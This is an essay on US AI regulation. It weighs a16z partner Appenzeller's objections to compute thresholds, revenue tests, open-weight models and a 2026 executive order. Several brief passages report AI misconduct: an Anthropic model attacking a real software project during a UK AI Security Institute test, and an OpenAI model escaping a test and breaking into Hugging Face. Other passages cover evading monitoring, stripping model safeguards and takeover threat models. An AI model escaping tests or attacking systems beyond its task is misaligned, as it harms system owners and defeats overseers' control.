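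Appenzeller named none of these startups. In its 2024 letter, a16z said that even early-stage companies "routinely" exceed $100 million in training costs, but it cited how much they had raised from investors as evidence. SB 1047's test was whether a company spent that much on training a single model. A company can raise $100 million and spread it over several models, salaries and inference without meeting that test.

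Perault raised the lawmakers' best reply, that a developer with that much computing has great power and should accept the responsibility. Appenzeller answered that Google or Meta can hire "an army of lawyers", but working with an outside auditor would greatly slow down a few PhD students training a model. Neither side estimated the cost of compliance. If it cost $1 million, that would be 1% of a $100 million training budget, and delay would probably hurt more than the expense.

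Some cost thresholds are based on a company's spending over its whole life. Perault noted that, without a time limit, any startup that keeps training models will eventually exceed them. Lawmakers can easily fix this by adding a time limit. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill covering companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model.

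Running totals also create odd results when companies merge. Appenzeller imagined two firms that have each spent $55 million and would pass $100 million if they merged. The example is a valid objection to a company-wide total but not to SB 1047's per-model test, because merging two firms doesn't merge their models.

He expected most of the gaming of thresholds to come from large companies. A company could pay a firm abroad to train a model, take the result back as an open model and say it didn't know how much compute had been used. SB 53 partly covers this case because it applies to anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, as well as whoever carried it out. Proving who commissioned a foreign training run could still be difficult.

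### Whether size tracks danger

Appenzeller's last argument matters most to people who support thresholds for safety reasons. He said he had "a hard time" seeing a correlation between a model's size and its safety. A model needs to be large to know a great deal about everything, but a small one can know a single subject in depth. He gave the example of a small model fine-tuned to answer questions about rockets. Without a specific account of the threat, he saw no reason to assume the large model would be more dangerous.

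His example shows that a compute threshold can miss dangerous specialized models, but large models may still be riskier on average. By his own account, a model that is both broad and deep has to be large, and a harmful project that combines planning, programming and deceiving people would need that breadth.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper on training compute as a regulatory tool. They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, and that developers can calculate it early and outsiders can verify it. Because they considered it an imperfect proxy, they would use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would base safeguards on tests of the model. They also wanted regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

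Wiener defended SB 1047 in similar terms. Developers had already tested the public models of 2024 for highly hazardous capabilities, and all of those models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The threshold exempted them from further duties and reserved the safety tests for larger models, whose abilities were still unknown. SB 53's rules for revising its definitions reflect the same priorities. Under the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the Department of Technology is to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

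Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay on compute thresholds that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, partly because better data and techniques applied after the main training can make a small model outperform a larger one. She concluded that the thresholds then in force were likely to fail. Appenzeller would drop such thresholds, but Hooker recommended adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

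The best new evidence came in December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter. Another commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

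Appenzeller feared that a fixed threshold would catch harmless models as chips improved. Kaplan's figures suggest that it could also miss powerful models as better training methods reduced the compute they needed. Both can happen at once. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. To keep covering it, a regulator would have to lower the threshold about tenfold, while faster chips were bringing more small developers up to it.

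A dispute over such a lower threshold had already begun in Washington. A draft federal safety bill that leaked in October 2026 treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. Anthropic's head of federal affairs confirmed that the company had shared the draft with congressional offices (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later said the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since some frontier models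 had used less than a tenth of the 10^27 operations Sacks cited.

Kaplan doesn't think a different single number would solve the problem. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes his evidence on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic proposes to judge finished models by what they can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors, with outside evaluators checking the results. These tests would measure danger more directly than a count of operations, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. With a compute threshold, a developer can still know before training starts that it will have to run them.

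### Regulating use, and revenue as a fallback

Appenzeller would prefer to regulate neither computing nor cost. He said that in the past, governments let people develop databases and web servers freely and regulated how people used them. He pointed out that laws against child sexual abuse material already apply to image generators, and that nearly every image-generation site now filters its output as a result. He said he probably couldn't write a perfect law for AI research and development, whereas people broadly agree on how a finished product should behave.

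The approach suits harms that a company can prevent in its product or that courts can punish afterwards, but it does less about risks that arise before there is a product. Kaplan's main worry is AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, which could happen inside a laboratory that has sold nothing. Wiener complained that a16z had offered no realistic alternative for reducing the risk of catastrophe. The firm replied, correctly, that using AI to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks is already a crime. But a criminal penalty cannot undo a catastrophe, and it may not deter someone willing to cause one.

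If lawmakers insist on a threshold, Appenzeller wants it based on revenue. A company with $500 million in sales usually has lawyers and accountants, so new rules would be "a speed bump" rather than a threat to its survival. Inflation also erodes a revenue threshold slowly. At 3% a year, a dollar would take more than 230 years to lose 99.9% of its value, the equivalent of the thousandfold gain in chip speed he cites.

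His own exception was the company with tens of employees that reached a $500 million annual rate after about 15 months. SB 53 would burden it less than he and Perault implied, even if it had trained a frontier model. The law counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, while an annual rate scales recent sales up to a full year. If this company's sales had grown steadily from zero, it would have taken in only about $310 million over the 15 months. Its heavier duties would begin a year or so later, when it might have more staff to handle them.

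The bigger weakness is that revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance but is a poor measure of what its models can do. The essay mentions a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion a year, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came close to in 2025. Even a much lower threshold would not cover a well-funded laboratory with no product.

California and New York both adopted the kind of revenue threshold Appenzeller and Perault had recommended, but kept the compute threshold they had argued against. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. New York then replaced its cost test with a $500 million revenue test.

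## His views on AI danger and open models

Appenzeller sees no clear link between a model's size and its danger, and he also doubts the dangers themselves. When Perault asked about safety in a16z's December 2025 conversation, he replied that people who worry about AI don't agree on a threat model. He then discussed two threats he had heard about, AI taking over the world and AI helping people do harm. He dismissed both because of what models could not yet do, so the year of progress since then bears on his reasons.

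### Takeover

Appenzeller said the idea that AI will take over the world and kill everyone is "kind of funny" to anyone who uses the models. In his view, they make mistakes all the time, go down dead ends and need someone to get them out. He said they were "light years away" from acting on their own. He thought they could run for a couple of minutes, or perhaps a couple of hours on very simple tasks, but failed at anything more complex.

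The research organisation METR measures this ability by the length of task a model can complete on half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the figure at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months after the conversation came out. Mozilla estimates that the figure for closed models doubles every five and a half months, which would make it about four and a half times as large after a year.

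Appenzeller's complaint that models need constant tending is still partly right. A model with a 12-hour score fails about half the 12-hour tasks it tries, and METR's tasks are mostly software jobs with clearer instructions than most work has. But his estimate of what models could do was out of date within months.

To take over, an AI system would need both the ability and a goal that the people in charge of it oppose. Appenzeller argued almost entirely that AI lacks the ability, so his case weakens as models improve. Beyang Liu, in the episode discussed below, argued that AI lacks the motive, saying there was no danger of a model's acquiring "a mind of its own". We learn little about a model's motives from how long it can work, and more from how it behaves when it has the chance to do harm. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI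 Security Institute. The Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The attack was very far from a takeover of the world, but it makes lack of motive a weaker reassurance than Liu supposed.

### Whether models can innovate

Appenzeller also said that models "can't really innovate". Drawing on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had called them ghosts, he described them as echoes of the past that play human data back to us. He reasoned that if a model can answer a question clearly, the answer is probably already on the internet.

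Two mathematical results from late 2026 contradict this. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's model, and says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

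People contributed less to the second result. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it.

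Both proofs combine techniques that mathematicians had already published, as most human mathematics does. This doesn't support Appenzeller's argument, which depends on the answers themselves being online. No search engine could have found either proof before it existed. But the proofs are limited evidence about danger, because in mathematics a computer can check each attempt, so a model can try many ideas and keep the one that works. Biology has no equivalent, so success in proving theorems doesn't mean that a model could design a new pathogen.

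### Misuse and the biology trial

Appenzeller used the claim about innovation to question the risk of misuse. A model might explain how to make a biological weapon, but he thought he could find the same information with a Google search, so he had "a hard time following" this threat too. This argument could hold despite the mathematical proofs, since someone who wants to do harm may need only what is already known. The objection is that using information takes different skills from finding it, and a model can help by answering follow-up questions, choosing between conflicting instructions and suggesting why an experiment failed.

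Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. In a real laboratory, the novices attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

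The result weakly supports Appenzeller. Only nine people completed the core set, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, and the models have improved since.

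Anthropic takes the risk from its newer models more seriously than Appenzeller does. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. This threshold covers the case Appenzeller dismissed, in which a model helps someone apply existing knowledge. Anthropic's decision is a precaution, however, and does not measure how much the model helps people. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

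The evidence against him is stronger in computer security. In a November report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. It cites public reports that the attacker used an AI tool for testing network defences, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A bank's defences are specific to that bank, so an attacker can't simply look up a way through them.

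### The Beyang Liu episode

Appenzeller had touched on the same subjects a few weeks earlier, when he and Casado interviewed Liu. The available transcript of a16z's episode is machine-generated and labels the speakers only by letter. Speaker A welcomes "Guido" and Speaker B speaks for Sourcegraph, so A is probably Casado, B Liu and C Appenzeller. Anyone quoting the episode should still check the wording and the speaker against the audio.

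Liu explained why his company, Sourcegraph, uses Chinese models in its coding agent, Amp. He still preferred closed American models, Claude Sonnet or GPT-5, for the hardest work. But Amp gives narrower jobs, such as searching a large body of code, to smaller agents. An open-weight model is often faster and cheaper for these jobs, and Sourcegraph can train it further for them. The open models that worked best in his tests were all Chinese, and the company ran them on servers in the United States. He worried that software companies worldwide would come to depend on Chinese models.

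He blamed American policy in part on a story from the early days of ChatGPT that AI would bring either utopia or a "Terminator" ending. He said people who used the models had learned their limits, but the story had reached policymakers and made them less willing to tolerate open models. Appenzeller agreed that daily use makes a takeover hard to imagine, and suggested that some policymakers don't use the models every day.

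Casado was less sure that policy was the cause. He called regulation "the easy answer" but said he didn't know how true it was. Later he guessed that talk of making developers liable, together with copyright lawsuits, had left American companies "gun shy", even though the liability rules never arrived. Liu thought this could well be right but said he had no inside knowledge of the laboratories. In its blurb for the January rerun, a16z stated the guess as fact, referring to "the regulatory fear that killed American open-source development".

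Appenzeller said that some state rules apply to anyone who makes a model available in the state, so in theory a single state could set policy for the whole country. Nobody had yet tested the rules in court. He thought this legal risk made it extremely hard for a small startup to build an open-weight model.

The point about reach is a good one, especially for open models. A company that runs its own service can block customers in one state, but it can't control where people take a model they have downloaded. It can only write a restriction into the licence, and Appenzeller told Perault that some open models now have licences that exclude the European Union. His conclusion about small startups is harder to support, because he didn't say which laws he meant. SB 53's compute threshold is far above what most startups use. The New York bill then awaiting the governor's decision was a better example,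 because it set a low threshold for distilled models, but the governor signed a version with a revenue test instead.

### Whether fear of liability slowed American open models

In December Appenzeller made the claim to Perault more carefully than the blurb did, saying that open-model innovation in the United States had slowed "in part" because companies were starting to worry about being sued. He did not name any company that had held back a model for this reason.

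Writing for the Chinese technology site GeekPark, 宇航猿 (2026) offers another explanation in *为什么美国做不出顶尖开源模型？* ("Why can't America make top open-source models?"), arguing that the economics of frontier models favour keeping them closed. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and it stays competitive for only 12 to 24 months. The developer has to earn the money back in that time by charging for access, which is difficult if customers can download the model and run it themselves. Volunteers can't build these models as they built Linux, because training takes months on a huge cluster of GPUs, which nobody can crowdsource. That leaves only companies with another source of income to release them openly, as Meta did with Llama.

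Chinese developers face similar costs but get more help paying them. The House report describes them as sustaining heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. None of its five main findings mentions liability or state law. It concludes that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Techstrong.it, a trade publication, names commercial pressure as one reason American companies keep their models behind paid interfaces, but also cites safety concerns, which are closer to Appenzeller's explanation.

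Events in 2026 also count against liability as the main cause. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, by far the strongest American open model, and the startup Reflection announced its first open model, Beam. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that the two had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. By then SB 53 had been in force for nine months and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, so American companies returned to open models while state regulation was growing.

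This doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Meta can afford lawsuits that would ruin a company of seven people, and the federal threat to open models had just receded. In July the Trump administration considered banning or limiting them. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them, which OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign. The administration then dropped the idea. Some still want to reduce the legal risk. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, for example, proposes a legal safe harbour for developers who release weights. "In part" is therefore defensible, but business strategy and Chinese subsidies explain more.

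### Whether restricting US developers is futile

Appenzeller also argued that American restrictions can't keep capable models from criminals. He said that if US companies are barred from offering a model, anyone can download a similar one from China or from Mistral in France, and that "bad guys don't tend to follow rules." He asked what benefit was left to justify the burden on American developers.

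He was right that the foreign models would be easy to get. Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most of the capable open models were Chinese by September 2026. Large American companies depend on them too. Airbnb told House investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, where they help with about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

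But the foreign models arrive later, and the delay is useful. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The House report gives the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. By September an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level, and anyone with a few thousand dollars for computing could strip out its safeguards. Withholding Mythos therefore delayed public access to such capabilities by about five months, which is plenty of time to repair software only if the people responsible know what to look for.

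Foreign progress also depends partly on American models. The House report cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American frontier models and copy their abilities. If Chinese developers rely heavily on this copying to keep up, limiting access to an American model would also slow its foreign imitators. Appenzeller argues as if American rules can't affect Chinese models.

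The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. A ban on releasing weights would send users to foreign suppliers. But SB 53 only requires disclosure, and the public can learn from American developers' reports regardless of what Chinese companies do.

The House chairmen share his and Liu's concern about dependence but want more government action, whereas Liu had advised the government to step back and let the market work. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A ban would have drawbacks for security as well as for business. 宇航猿 reports that after an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company had to use one of Zhipu's open models on its own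 machines to work out what had happened.

### The 2026 executive order

Mythos also changed the White House's position. On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. On 2 June 2026 he signed his own, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up government testing of the most capable models before release.

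The order's requirements apply to federal agencies. It gave them 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies. The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence. The legal journal Just Security points out that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress.

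Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues that the case against special oversight ended when a model became powerful enough to threaten national security. Opponents of regulation had denied that this would ever happen, and when it did, even an administration that shared their views had to respond. The article also acknowledges that the order covers only cyber risks and doesn't specify what happens if a model proves unacceptably dangerous.

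In practice the arrangement has been less voluntary than its text suggests. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it generally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the result is effectively licensing, and warns that a president could use it to reward friends and punish enemies. The agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House still had not published it in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

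Parts of the order match Appenzeller's views. It has a specific threat model, relies on tests of what a model can do instead of a count of operations, and directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such prosecutions regulate use, which he prefers, but the testing takes place before anyone has used the model. Officials with strong political reasons to leave developers alone concluded that prosecuting misuse afterwards would not be enough, though their decision doesn't prove that the danger is as great as they fear.

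The order leaves his question about foreign models unanswered. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the August framework explicitly places no restriction on open models after their release, and that it depends on the cooperation of companies that want the US government's goodwill. Chinese laboratories have no such incentive, so the government may get 30 days to review an American model while a Chinese one goes online without any American review.
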